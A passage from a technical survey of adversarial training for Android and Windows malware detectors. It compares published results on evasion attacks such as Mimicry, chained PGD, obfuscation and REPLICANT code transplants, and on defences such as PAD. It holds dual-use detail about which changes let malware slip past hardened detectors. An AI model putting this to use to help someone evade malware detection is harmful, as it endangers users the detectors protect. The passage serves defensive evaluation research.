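where *f* is the detector's maliciousness score, *c* is the squared distance between the edited vector and the original, and λ determines how heavily that distance counts. The search therefore prefers edits that lower the score a lot without changing much.

The attacks on real apps were simpler. Two of them hid text or function names in the code, and two changed how the app declares its permissions. The attacks on MaMaDroid, a detector that records how often calls pass between groups of code, moved code from one group to another. The table shows the share of altered apps that each detector caught.

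| Detector and altered part of the app | No retraining | Salt and Pepper | Coordinate Greedy | Same attack on real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear DREBIN: random code features | 65% | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| Linear DREBIN: text in the code | 80% | 85% | 78% | 92% |
| Linear DREBIN: all permissions | 42% | 55% | 53% | 88% |
| Linear DREBIN: random permissions | 47% | 53% | 59% | 84% |
| DREBIN network: random code features | 77% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
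| DREBIN network: text in the code | 84% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| DREBIN network: all permissions | 61% | 62% | 50% | 88% |
| DREBIN network: random permissions | 59% | 63% | 51% | 81% |
| MaMaDroid: random moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid: moves chosen from app statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Training on altered feature vectors gave the linear detector some protection. Across its four attacks, detection rose by an average of 9 percentage points with Coordinate Greedy and 7 with Salt and Pepper, compared with 30 when training used the real attack. For the neural network, Coordinate Greedy lowered detection by an average of 5.5 points.

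The failure on MaMaDroid most likely happened because the edited vectors ignored the app's structure. When a real attack moves code between groups, some features fall and others rise in a coordinated way that depends on that structure. The detector was therefore not trained on examples like the real attack.

Training on apps that had actually been altered often improved detection of other attacks. For the linear detector, training on apps with randomly changed permissions raised detection of the attack on random code features by 29 points, slightly more than training on that attack itself did. The benefit was less reliable for the network, whose detection of the attack that changes all permissions fell by 7 points after training on either code attack.

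Most of these attacks apply a fixed kind of change without using feedback from the detector. The retrained detectors may therefore have learned to recognise the traces of that change. If so, the results overstate how well training on actually altered apps protects against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

Berger and colleagues' results also differ from those of Bostani and colleagues, who found roughly the reverse. Training on JSMA's edited vectors gave the DREBIN network substantial protection and the linear detector almost none. The two studies used different training attacks, test attacks and amounts of training. Bostani and colleagues conclude that examples from working apps help to preserve performance on unaltered apps but improve robustness only under some conditions. That conclusion seems safer than a general rule for or against training on edited vectors.

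### A reported gain on Windows malware

The main evidence for training on edited vectors to detect Windows malware comes from *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, a February 2025 conference paper by Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues. They trained a neural network on 2,381 features of each file, used FGSM with ε = 0.025 to edit the malicious vectors, and trained a second network on both the original and edited vectors. They then tested both networks on separate files, including working malware that five attacks had altered.

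They report better overall accuracy in every test, but each test set mixes altered malware with 27,035 ordinary files. Readers can calculate the gain on altered malware alone from the published accuracies and file counts.

| Altered part of the file | Caught by the first network | Caught after FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and unused space | 90% | 94% |
| Contents of the DOS header | 87% | 93% |
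| Enlarged DOS header | 91% | 93% |
| Content inserted before the first section | 90% | 93% |
| Added harmless content (GAMMA) | 74% | 73% |

On this calculation, FGSM training helped a little against four attacks and not at all against GAMMA, the most effective of the five.

These estimates rely on overall accuracy because the other published figures are inconsistent. Adding malicious files to a test can't create false alarms, so it shouldn't lower precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. But the first network's precision falls from 99.6% on ordinary files to 96.9% when the test adds malware with altered padding. One guess is that the correct labels and the network's verdicts were swapped for the altered files, which would make precision wrong but not affect overall accuracy.

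Even the gains on the other four attacks may not reflect greater robustness, because the FGSM-trained network flagged more files of every kind. It caught 88.5% of unaltered malware, up from 84.2%, but the published figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 46 to about 125 among 13,494 harmless files. If each network's threshold were set to give the same false positive rate, some or all of the gains could disappear.

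The altered files were also made to evade MalConv, and Lobascio and colleagues didn't rerun the attacks against either of their own networks. The test therefore measures how well the networks recognise files designed to evade a different detector. AIMED, by contrast, checks whether its altered files evade the detector it is attacking.

Differences in training could also have produced a real advantage. Lobascio and colleagues applied FGSM using the gradients of the network they were trying to improve, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues had to use gradients from another model. Lobascio and colleagues also had 57,293 malicious files to draw on, far more than the 1,500 used to retrain the forest. To find out whether either difference matters, someone would need to attack the FGSM-trained network directly and compare it with the original network at the same false positive rate.

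## Testing combined changes

An attacker can combine several changes in the same malicious program, such as adding bytes at the end, relocating code and renaming a section. A detector that withstands each of these changes separately may still miss a program with all three, so a tester has to also test combinations.

### Unions and compositions

Let 𝒯<sub>1</sub>, …, 𝒯<sub>k</sub> be the transformation families in the attacker's capability set. An attacker who picks one family for each program can turn a program *z* into any member of the union:

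$$U(z)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{k}\{\,T_n\circ\cdots\circ T_1(z)\;:\;T_1,\dots,T_n\in\mathcal{T}_i\,\}$$

Here *T*<sub>1</sub> is the first change, *T*<sub>2</sub> the second, and so on for as many steps as the budget allows. An attacker who can apply several families to the same program can reach any member of the composition:

$$C(z)=\{\,T_n\circ\cdots\circ T_1(z)\;:\;T_1,\dots,T_n\in\mathcal{T}_1\cup\cdots\cup\mathcal{T}_k\,\}$$

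The composition includes every sequence that stays within one family, so *U*(*z*) is a subset of *C*(*z*). A detector that withstands the composition therefore withstands the union, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, the invented detector with equal weights caught malware altered with A or B alone but missed malware altered with both.

The same thing can happen to any detector that adds up weights. Suppose it gives a malicious program a score of *s* and flags scores of *t* or more. If the families affect different features, and family *i* can lower the score by at most *d*<sub>i</sub>, then the conditions for catching every altered version are:

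$$\text{union: } \max_i d_i \le s-t \qquad\qquad \text{composition: } \sum_i d_i \le s-t$$

Suppose a malware sample scores above the detection threshold by a margin of 3, and each of four families of changes lowers the score by 2. If the effects add, the detector still catches the sample after changes from any one family but misses it after changes from any two. In a neural network the effects don't necessarily add, so two changes may partly cancel or may lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

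A tester also cannot try every combination. With *m* transformations and *n* steps there are *m*<sup>n</sup> sequences, so 10 transformations and 5 steps give 100,000. If the ten transformations belong to five families of two, only 5 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 160 of those sequences stay within one family. A sixth step raises the totals to 1,000,000 and 320. There are fewer distinct cases than sequences, because many sequences produce the same file or the same features. But an attacker who can switch 20 yes/no features independently can still choose from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, feature lists.

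### Training on the strongest of several attacks

One response is to train on several attacks at once. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, did this for Android detectors with what they call a mixture of attacks. For each malicious app, they run several attack methods *h*, possibly with several sets of allowed changes *M*, and train on whichever result gives the detector the highest loss:

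$$(\tilde h,\tilde M)=\arg\max_{h,\,M}\; L\big(f_\theta(h(M;x)),\,y\big)$$

If four attacks on an app produce losses of 0.4, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the detector trains only on the result of the second attack, which has the highest loss.

The mixture in the experiments contained four versions of PGD, which differ in how they turn the gradient into a step. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> version changes the most influential feature, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> version moves each feature in proportion to its gradient, and the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> version moves every feature by the same amount. The fourth uses Adam, a standard optimization method that adapts the step for each feature. All four then round the result to the nearest permitted list of ones and zeros.

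This is mainly a mixture of search methods, because all four attacks could make the same changes, which included adding many kinds of feature and removing those that an app can hide or rename. Li and Li made this set of changes as large as they could, because an exact search over a larger set always finds a loss at least as high. Every attack in training could therefore already combine feature changes, but it was uncertain whether the search would find the harmful combinations.

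They used DREBIN and a newer collection of apps from the second half of 2017, taken from the AndroZoo repository. Besides a single network trained on the mixture, they trained ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. In the diversified ensemble, most networks also train on a different attack each. They then ran 26 attacks on 800 malicious apps from each collection. The table shows the percentage of apps that two of the hardened detectors caught under some of these attacks.

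| Attack | In the training mixture? | DREBIN, single network | DREBIN, diversified ensemble | AndroZoo, single network | AndroZoo, diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| PGD, ℓ<sub>1</sub> | Yes | 90.1 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| PGD, ℓ<sub>2</sub> | Yes | 96.0 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| PGD, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Yes | 72.4 | 84.5 | 52.4 | 88.1 |
| PGD, Adam | Yes | 96.6 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
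| Grosse and colleagues' attack | No | 92.0 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Salt and Pepper | No | 95.0 | 95.8 | 69.8 | 97.0 |
| GDKDE | No | 70.1 | 71.1 | 30.6 | 50.9 |
| Mimicry, 30 harmless apps | No | 80.4 | 77.8 | 22.9 | 46.3 |

An unhardened network caught almost none of the DREBIN apps under the gradient-based attacks, so the training helped. But whether an attack was in the training mixture doesn't reliably predict how well the detectors did against it. The single network caught 92% of apps under Grosse and colleagues' attack, which it had not trained on. That attack adds influential features one at a time, much as the ℓ<sub>1</sub> version of PGD can, so it resembles an attack the network had trained on.

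The more unfamiliar attacks use information about harmless apps. GDKDE follows the gradient but also moves the malware's features towards combinations common among harmless apps. Mimicry copies features from harmless apps, and here it tried 30 of them as guides for each malicious app. Both attacks were very effective on AndroZoo, where Li and Li suggest that malicious and harmless apps have more similar features even before an attack. If so, some of the altered apps may come close to a feature collision.

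Even the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack, which was part of the mixture, often evaded the single network. It ran for up to 1,000 steps in the test but only 100 in training, and the researchers think the training version was too weak.

Training on the mixture also made the detectors raise more false alarms. On DREBIN, the single network's false positive rate rose from 0.32% to 3.66%, or from 27 to about 310 of the roughly 8,500 harmless apps in the test set. Li and Li didn't recalibrate the detectors to a common false positive rate, so some of the gain under attack may come from flagging more apps overall.

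### Running attacks one after another

The researchers also chained the attacks in an iterative version of the mixture, where each round starts from the strongest result of the previous one, for up to five rounds. The columns below show, in order, the best single PGD attack, a mixture that can use a different PGD attack for each app, the chained version of that mixture, and a chain that can also use GDKDE. Each figure is the percentage of altered apps that the detector caught.

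| Detector | Best single PGD attack | Best PGD attack for each app | PGD attacks chained | Chained, with GDKDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, single network | 72.4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| DREBIN, ensemble | 81.8 | 71.0 | 38.3 | 36.1 |
| DREBIN, diversified ensemble | 84.5 | 79.6 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| AndroZoo, single network | 52.4 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 19.1 |
| AndroZoo, ensemble | 88.4 | 83.9 | 59.6 | 36.5 |
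| AndroZoo, diversified ensemble | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.8 | 30.1 |

Chaining attacks lowered detection in every row, and by 33 points for the DREBIN ensemble. The detectors had trained on the same four attacks, and chaining those attacks added no new kind of change. But the chain could search for up to five times as many rounds as a single attack, and Li and Li didn't run any one attack by itself for that long. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from alternating between methods and how much from searching longer.

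Against the chained attacks, the ensembles did better than the single network on AndroZoo and worse on DREBIN. This loosely fits the same paper's theoretical result that an ensemble can have a smaller error than its best member but can do very badly if its members are weak against the attack.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing combinations of different types of changes. The researchers used an existing tool to obfuscate apps in four ways, separately and then all together. These are the percentages of apps caught on the AndroZoo dataset.

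| Change to the app | Unhardened network | Single network trained on the mixture | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden function calls | 98.0 | 99.1 | 96.3 |
| Encrypted text | 95.2 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| Renamed variables | 96.8 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Added junk code | 31.4 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| All four | 13.8 | 48.3 | 96.6 |

The single hardened network caught at least 86.7% of apps with any one change but only 48.3% with all four. If the four changes caused misses independently, it would have caught about 81% of the latter. This is what one would expect from a detector that is robust to each change alone but not to the changes combined.

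The sample for the combined change seems to have been very small. All the published percentages fit a set of 29 apps, of which the single network caught 14. With so few apps, the true detection rate could differ from this by chance and lie anywhere between about 31% and 66%. The percentages for junk code fit a larger set of 105 apps, so the tests probably didn't all use the same apps. The apps that survived all four alterations may therefore be unusual.

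However, the diversified ensemble caught nearly all of the same apps, and on DREBIN the single network caught 98.2% of apps with all four changes.

An attacker can also chain whole attack generators by feeding one tool's output files into another. A fair test has to give the chain and the single tools the same total budget. It should also run one tool twice, to separate the effect of a second kind of change from that of a second attempt. And it has to check that the final files still work, because each tool can break the program. If two tools each leave 80% of files working and the failures are independent, only 64% still work after both.

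This problem is serious even for a chain of feature edits. Li and Li turned the edited feature lists back into apps and tested ten. Two didn't run even before they were altered. Of the other eight, three ran after alteration, two installed but didn't run, and three couldn't be installed. The detection rates above for chained attacks include all the edited feature lists, whether or not they correspond to working apps.

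With that reservation, the altered apps were also harder for commercial products to detect. The researchers submitted 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, which has more than 70 scanners. About 99% of the original apps had been flagged by at least 24 scanners, while most of the altered ones were flagged by fewer than 25. No app evaded every scanner, and some products, including Kaspersky's, were barely affected.

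More recent evidence from Windows supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly. When Kozak and colleagues reran their attacks, EXE-scanner withstood GAMMA, which only adds sections, but not MAB-Malware, which can make several kinds of change. The two tools also search differently, so the wider choice of changes is only one possible reason for the different results.

### PAD and its measure of unusual inputs

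The chained attacks prompted a more ambitious defence, *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which adds a second network to measure how unusual an app's features are. This network learns to give low scores to ordinary apps and high scores to copies in which at least half of the features, chosen at random, are set to their maximum value. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary apps in a validation set exceed it.

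The system accepts the malware detector's verdict unless the app's score is above the threshold, which marks it as unusual, and the detector classifies it as harmless. In that case the system answers "not sure" and sends the app for further analysis. An attacker therefore has to make malware look harmless without making it look unusual. The reported accuracy under attack appears to count "not sure" as a success for the defence, since the researchers define a successful attack as one that fools both networks.

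Training hardens the two networks together. For each malicious app, the training attack searches for the altered features *x*′ that maximize

$$J(x') = L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,\text{malicious}\big)-\lambda\,\psi(x')$$

where ψ is the measure of unusualness and λ sets how much it counts. At every step the attack tries the ℓ<sub>1</sub>, ℓ<sub>2</sub> and ℓ<sub>∞</sub> versions of a PGD step, keeps the best of the three, and continues from there. The earlier mixture instead ran each attack to the end before choosing one.

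The design of ψ makes this search easier. The second network is convex, so ψ curves upwards like a bowl. Subtracting enough of ψ from a sufficiently smooth loss leaves a surface with a single peak, so an attack that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

Li, Cui and colleagues prove two results about this training. The first limits how far the attack can fall short of the best alteration *x*\* after *T* steps from the original features *x*:

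$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x_T)}{J(x^*)-J(x)}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{d}\,\rho\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of features, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on the curvature of the loss and ψ. The left side is the share of the original gap that remains, so 0 would mean the attack had found the worst case.

The limit is very loose at the scale of the experiments. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, even the most favourable value, ρ = 1, gives exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the theorem guarantees only that the attack closes about 1% of the gap. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 23,000 steps. The search may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

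The result also requires ψ to curve strongly enough to outweigh the loss everywhere. The researchers measured the curvature at 100 random apps from each of their two collections and found it close to zero in most directions. In one collection, Malscan, it was still positive in some directions, so the condition probably doesn't hold fully there.

The second theorem concerns the detector's parameters. During training, the average gradient of the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of passes through the data, until it reaches a floor that depends on the error in the attack search. A small gradient means that training has settled, but the remaining loss may still be high. Neither theorem establishes how many altered apps the detector will catch or covers changes to features outside the allowed set.

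The researchers also argue that robustness to edited feature lists should carry over to real apps, because the lists an attacker can actually produce are a subset of those allowed in training. This holds if the detector withstands the most evasive list in the larger set. PAD's training only approximates that worst case, so tests are needed to show whether the protection carries over.

### How PAD performed

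The experiments used the datasets DREBIN and Malscan, which has 11,583 malicious and 11,613 harmless apps from 2011 to 2018. The researchers ran 13 attacks that ignored the second network and 18 that took it into account, and many methods appeared in both groups in different forms. Their main claim is that accuracy exceeds 83.45% against 27 attacks and drops by less than 2.16 percentage points on unaltered apps.

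That figure of 27 leaves out the four attacks that did best on Malscan. All four were versions of Mimicry, guided by either 10 or 30 harmless apps and run with or without knowledge of the second network. PAD caught between 53.7% and 69.1% of apps under these attacks. On DREBIN, PAD caught at least 81.2% of apps in 30 of the 31 tests, and the exception was again Mimicry.

The table gives the percentage of malware caught under attacks that took the whole system into account. It compares PAD with a network trained on a version of the earlier mixture that used three PGD attacks.

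| Attack | DREBIN, earlier mixture | DREBIN, PAD | Malscan, earlier mixture | Malscan, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 80.9 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 87.6 | 90.9 | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Best PGD attack for each app | 80.6 | 89.1 | 61.8 | 85.3 |
| PGD attacks chained | 69.6 | 88.7 | 47.1 | 83.5 |
| PAD's own training attack | 84.1 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 97.5 |
| Mimicry, 1 harmless app | 90.3 | 94.2 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
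| Mimicry, 10 harmless apps | 74.3 | 81.2 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Mimicry, 30 harmless apps | 70.6 | 74.3 | 52.5 | 53.7 |

PAD's clearest success is against chained attacks. Compared with letting the attacker choose freely among PGD attacks, chaining lowered PAD's detection by only 0.4 to 1.8 points, but lowered the earlier mixture's by 11 to 15 points. Extra false alarms can't explain this difference, because on Malscan the two detectors had similar false positive rates before the second network's threshold was applied (8.6% for PAD and 8.8% for the earlier mixture).

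However, all the combined attacks in these tests recombine the three PGD steps that PAD trained on. The attacks absent from its training were Mimicry and four gradient methods that only add features, such as the one from Grosse and colleagues. Mimicry was the most successful of these and the only one that didn't follow gradients. On Malscan, PAD did no better than the older training against the two stronger versions of Mimicry, give or take a point.

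Training on Mimicry for ten more rounds raised detection of its 30-app version on DREBIN from 74.3% to 83.6%, but made the detector worse on unaltered apps. Giving altered examples ten times as much weight also raised detection, to 85.3%, but lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 90.4% to 78.1%.

The reported drop of 2.16 points in overall accuracy also understates the increase in false alarms. On Malscan, PAD raised the false positive rate from 2.7% to 8.6%, roughly tripling the number of false alarms. Overall accuracy fell less because PAD missed less unaltered malware than an unhardened network did.

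Li, Cui and colleagues also built real apps from the edited feature lists. In a sample of 100 DREBIN apps, 80 originals passed an automated check of their behaviour, compared with 65 to 68 altered versions, depending on the attack. Detection on the real apps was similar to detection on the feature lists, good against the chained attack but limited against Mimicry.

### A challenge with undisclosed attacks

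In all these experiments, the same people chose the training attacks and the test attacks. The AICS 2019 challenge, organized by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, separated the two roles. The organizers hid the feature names and gave competing teams 12,536 training examples, none of which was altered malware. The teams then had to classify 3,133 test examples, some of which the organizers had altered by undisclosed methods.

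*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry. Since the team didn't know which changes were possible, it trained an ensemble of networks on small changes to the features, whether or not a working program could have the resulting features. After the organizers released the correct labels, a version with five networks classified 76.02% of the altered examples correctly.

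The same researchers tested their framework on DREBIN, where they knew which features an attacker could change and trained on those changes. Their ensemble caught an average of 98.49% of altered apps under 11 grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the features and training data but not the detector. Under nine white-box attacks, it caught an average of 89.14%.

They attribute the gap between 98.49% and 76.02% to the lack of information about the attacks. This is plausible, but the tasks were also very different. In the challenge, teams had to sort Windows malware into five types using records of its behaviour, whereas the DREBIN task was to separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones. The challenge was also harder without any attack. The winning entry's F1 score on unaltered examples, averaged over the five types, was 88.3%.

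The DREBIN results allow a fairer comparison because the data and task are the same. Li, Li and colleagues trained one network with knowledge of which changes the attacker could make, and another with only small, unrestricted changes, as in the challenge. Averaged over the same 11 grey-box attacks, the first caught 96.9% of altered apps and the second 69.0%, a difference of about 28 points. The difference was largest for Grosse and colleagues' attack, where the first caught 97.0% and the second 11.8%.

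## Testing attackers who adapt to the hardened detector

The organizers of the AICS challenge altered their test programs without seeing the detectors that would classify them. A malware author, however, can wait for the new detector, watch how it responds and change the attack accordingly. A test that leaves out this adaptation can make a hardened detector look far more robust than it is. In one recent Android test, attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the attacker ignored part of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker took it into account.

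### Four ways to adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that an adaptive attacker can use any attack allowed by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. If the developer changes the defence after a test, the attacker can adapt to the change and attack again.

Against a hardened malware detector, an attacker can adapt in four ways:

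- rerun the same attack, with the same changes and the same search, on the new detector
- search differently through the same changes
- gain new changes, such as another transformation family or more harmless code to copy
- target the defence mechanism, such as a second network that flags unusual programs

Replaying stored files that evaded the old detector tests none of these. In the invented detector with features *a* and *c*, suppose the attacker could always add either feature, but the stored files all contain *a* because the attacker happened to try it first. Training on them changes the weight of *a* to 0 and the weight of *c* to −6, so every stored file now scores 4 and the detector catches it. The replay gives an ASR of 0%. If the attacker reran the same attack, adding *a* would no longer help, but adding *c* would lower the score to −2 and succeed every time.

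A replay also involves no search, so it can't test whether a better search would evade the detector. The replayed files contain only changes the attacker already had, and whoever made them knew nothing about the new defence.

McFadden and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In their hardest black-box setting, the substitute model differed from the target in design, features and training period. Files made to evade the substitute evaded DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, only 4.2% of the time. The attack policy that produced them succeeded 41.1% of the time when it could query DRMD directly. Those detectors were unhardened. In the same researchers' experiment over time, fixed attack policies evaded hardened detectors about 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for newly trained policies in a separate test.

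### Principles of adaptive evaluation

The best-developed advice on adaptive testing comes from outside malware research. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences recently published at leading machine learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of every defence substantially, in most cases to that of an undefended model. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what attack the new one required.

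"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses it examined. It also finds some recurring principles, and these carry over to malware fairly well.

One approach is to keep the attack simple and aim it at the complete defence. If a product combines a neural network with a second check such as EXE-scanner, the tester attacks the final verdict. When one or two components decide the outcome, it makes sense to concentrate on those. For example, EXE-scanner relied heavily on the number of sections and the file size, so a test of it should include attacks that leave both unchanged.

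Another principle is that the attack's objective, the quantity its search tries to raise or lower, should reach its best value when the attack succeeds. Otherwise, even a perfect search will fail. For example, the Android defence PAD uses a second network to measure how unusual an app is. Its training attack maximizes the malware detector's loss minus λ times the unusualness. Suppose λ is 1, the detector classifies an app as harmless when the loss is above 1, and the second network flags an app when its unusualness is above 2.

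| Altered app | Loss | Unusualness | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 9 | 5 | 4 | Flagged as unusual |
| Version Y | 4 | 1 | 3 | Evades both networks |

The attack picks version X and fails, although version Y would have succeeded. A tester might then record the app as robustly detected. Trying several values of λ helps, since λ = 2 would favour version Y. A better objective would also stop rewarding extra progress against a network once the app evades it.

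Tramèr and colleagues also recommend trying different search methods on the same objective, including black-box methods where gradients are missing or misleading. Detectors made of decision trees need this, and so do many Android detectors, whose features can only be 0 or 1. An attack that follows gradients may end with a value such as 0.3 for a permission, which ordinary rounding turns back into 0, undoing the change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured the effect of rounding on attacks against PAD in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. The same standard attack succeeded 8.3% of the time with the better of two existing rounding methods, and 36.8% of the time with their method, which gives priority to the features that the attack moved furthest.

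The last principle applies to training. Several of the thirteen defences added a new mechanism to adversarial training, and many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to weak training attacks. If the attack used in training doesn't reliably find examples that fool the model, the model won't withstand a stronger attack.

When a tester runs several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests counting the best result for each example. For malware, let $s_a(z_i)$ be 1 if attack *a* produces a working version of program $z_i$ that evades the detector, and 0 otherwise. The success rate of an attacker who has the whole set 𝒜 of attacks is then:

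$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s_a(z_i)$$

If one attack works on four programs out of ten, another works on three, and only one program is vulnerable to both, an attacker who tries both attacks succeeds on six. The detector's exposure to this attacker is therefore 60%, although the average success rate of the two attacks is only 35%.

### The same code with a different search

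McFadden and colleagues' preprint of August 2026 has the most thorough test of a change in the attacker's search method. Their dataset contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They hardened seven detectors that use DREBIN features, using either the greedy APG attack or the learned REPLICANT attack. Both attacks had the same 3,143 pieces of harmless code to transplant and had access to the detector's score.

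Training took 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers attacked the current detector, added the new evasive examples to its training data and retrained it. REPLICANT started every round with a fresh policy, and the researchers kept all the evasive examples it produced while learning, including those from before its policy had stabilized.

Such examples become harder to find as a detector improves. In a smaller trial, when the length of REPLICANT's training stayed the same in every round, it produced 15,776 new examples in the first round but only 88 in the eleventh. Doubling the training length every five rounds raised the eleventh-round count to 3,444, so the main experiment used that schedule.

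The researchers then ran both attacks against every hardened detector, using malware from the two years after the detector's training data. The table gives success rates averaged over ten repetitions and two training years.

| Detector | Trained on APG, attacked with APG | Trained on APG, attacked with REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked with APG | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked with REPLICANT |
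|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (original DREBIN) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| SecSVM (linear, more even weights) | 49.3% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 13.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 19.6% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| HCC (neural network) | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 12.2% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
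| Mean | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Switching from APG to REPLICANT helped the attacker against only three of the seven APG-trained detectors: the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD. The gains against these three, between 67 and 74 percentage points, were large enough to make REPLICANT the better attack on average. Against the other four, REPLICANT did no better than APG, and against one of them, HCC, it did much worse.

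HCC, a network that learns to represent similar apps close together, is also the exception to the success of REPLICANT training. Training on REPLICANT's output let it stop most of REPLICANT's attacks but gave it little protection against APG, which still succeeded 51.2% of the time. Training on APG itself helped no more than that, given the variation between repetitions.

The linear SVM was still completely vulnerable to APG after fifteen rounds of APG training, so in this case rerunning the training attack was enough to reveal the problem.

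REPLICANT training keeps a large advantage over APG training even when an attacker tries both attacks and uses the better one for each detector. Such an attacker would succeed 16.6% of the time on average after REPLICANT training, compared with 65.7% after APG training.

These rates apply to malware that was fairly easy to detect, because the test used only programs that all the detectors caught before alteration. Unhardened detectors trained on 2021 data missed about 64% of malware from 2022 and 87% from 2023. An ASR of 10% does not cover those missed programs, which evaded detection without being altered.

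Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary detection. In the first month of testing, the mean F1 score fell from 80.4% to 77.3% with APG training and to 74.8% with REPLICANT training. SecSVM's score fell the most, from 78.7% to 60.8% after training on REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues don't report the true positive rate on unmodified apps at a fixed false positive rate, so attack success rates may be lower partly because the hardened detectors flag more apps of every kind.

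### Coverage of attack paths

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to how many attack paths the training covers. An attack path is a sequence of transplants, and 3,143 pieces of code already give about 4.9 million pairs. REPLICANT's partly random choices during training cover many more paths than APG's greedy ones, so the detector has less room to shift its reliance to features that the training attack never touched.

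The experiment is well designed to show that the attack procedure matters, since the detectors, the transplantable code and the attacker's access were the same for both procedures. It doesn't isolate coverage as the reason, because the procedures also differ in how much computing they use and probably in how many training examples they produce. The researchers report the number of examples for REPLICANT but not for APG.

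The attacks also differ in strength. The researchers' black-box tests give a rough idea of how well each attack worked on unhardened detectors when the substitute model matched the target. The figures are averages over three feature sets.

| Detector | APG before hardening | REPLICANT before hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SecSVM | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 94.5% | 96.5% |
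| HCC | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Random forest | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| RAMDA | 64.5% | 99.9% |
| DRMD | 25.2% | 90.2% |

The last three are the detectors on which APG training later failed against REPLICANT. Before any hardening, APG was a much weaker attack on all of them, so training on it may have left their worst weaknesses undiscovered. Tramèr and colleagues describe this problem with weak training attacks, and it fits these three detectors at least as well as coverage does.

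For the linear SVM, coverage seems a better explanation than attack strength. APG was as strong as REPLICANT against that detector, yet training on APG achieved nothing, while training on REPLICANT reduced both attacks' success rates to about 10%. HCC doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because it was still vulnerable to APG despite broad coverage and a strong attack in training.

Coverage alone can't be sufficient, at least for detectors that read raw bytes. Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on randomly relocated code, which must have produced varied examples, but this training gave very little protection. It probably matters that REPLICANT's examples are both varied and misleading.

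A direct test would train detectors on equal numbers of evasive examples from APG, from REPLICANT and from random choices of transplants. Another would remove REPLICANT examples until the rest used no more pieces of code than APG's do. If the advantage disappeared, coverage would be its likely cause.

McFadden and colleagues used random choice as an attack, though not for training. When every attack had the same code to transplant, random choice succeeded 59.4% of the time across all their black-box settings, compared with 56.6% for EvadeDroid's search method and 65.2% for APG. Some published searches were therefore hardly better than random choice, so withstanding one of them is weak evidence that a detector would withstand a good search.

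### Attackers with more code to transplant

The researchers ran a separate test of changes the detectors had not been trained on. They divided the transplantable code in half, hardened the detectors with one half, and first attacked them using only that half. They then repeated the attack five times, each time giving the attacker another 10% of the full collection, until the attacker had all of it. The table gives means over the seven detectors.

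| Trained on | APG with the training half | REPLICANT with the training half | REPLICANT with all the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APG | 26.6% | 49.5% | 96.1% |
| REPLICANT | 14.6% | 8.7% | 91.3% |

REPLICANT training protected the detector very well when the attacker had only the same code as the developer, but hardly at all once the attacker also had the rest of the code. It outperformed APG training at every stage, though its lead against REPLICANT attacks shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

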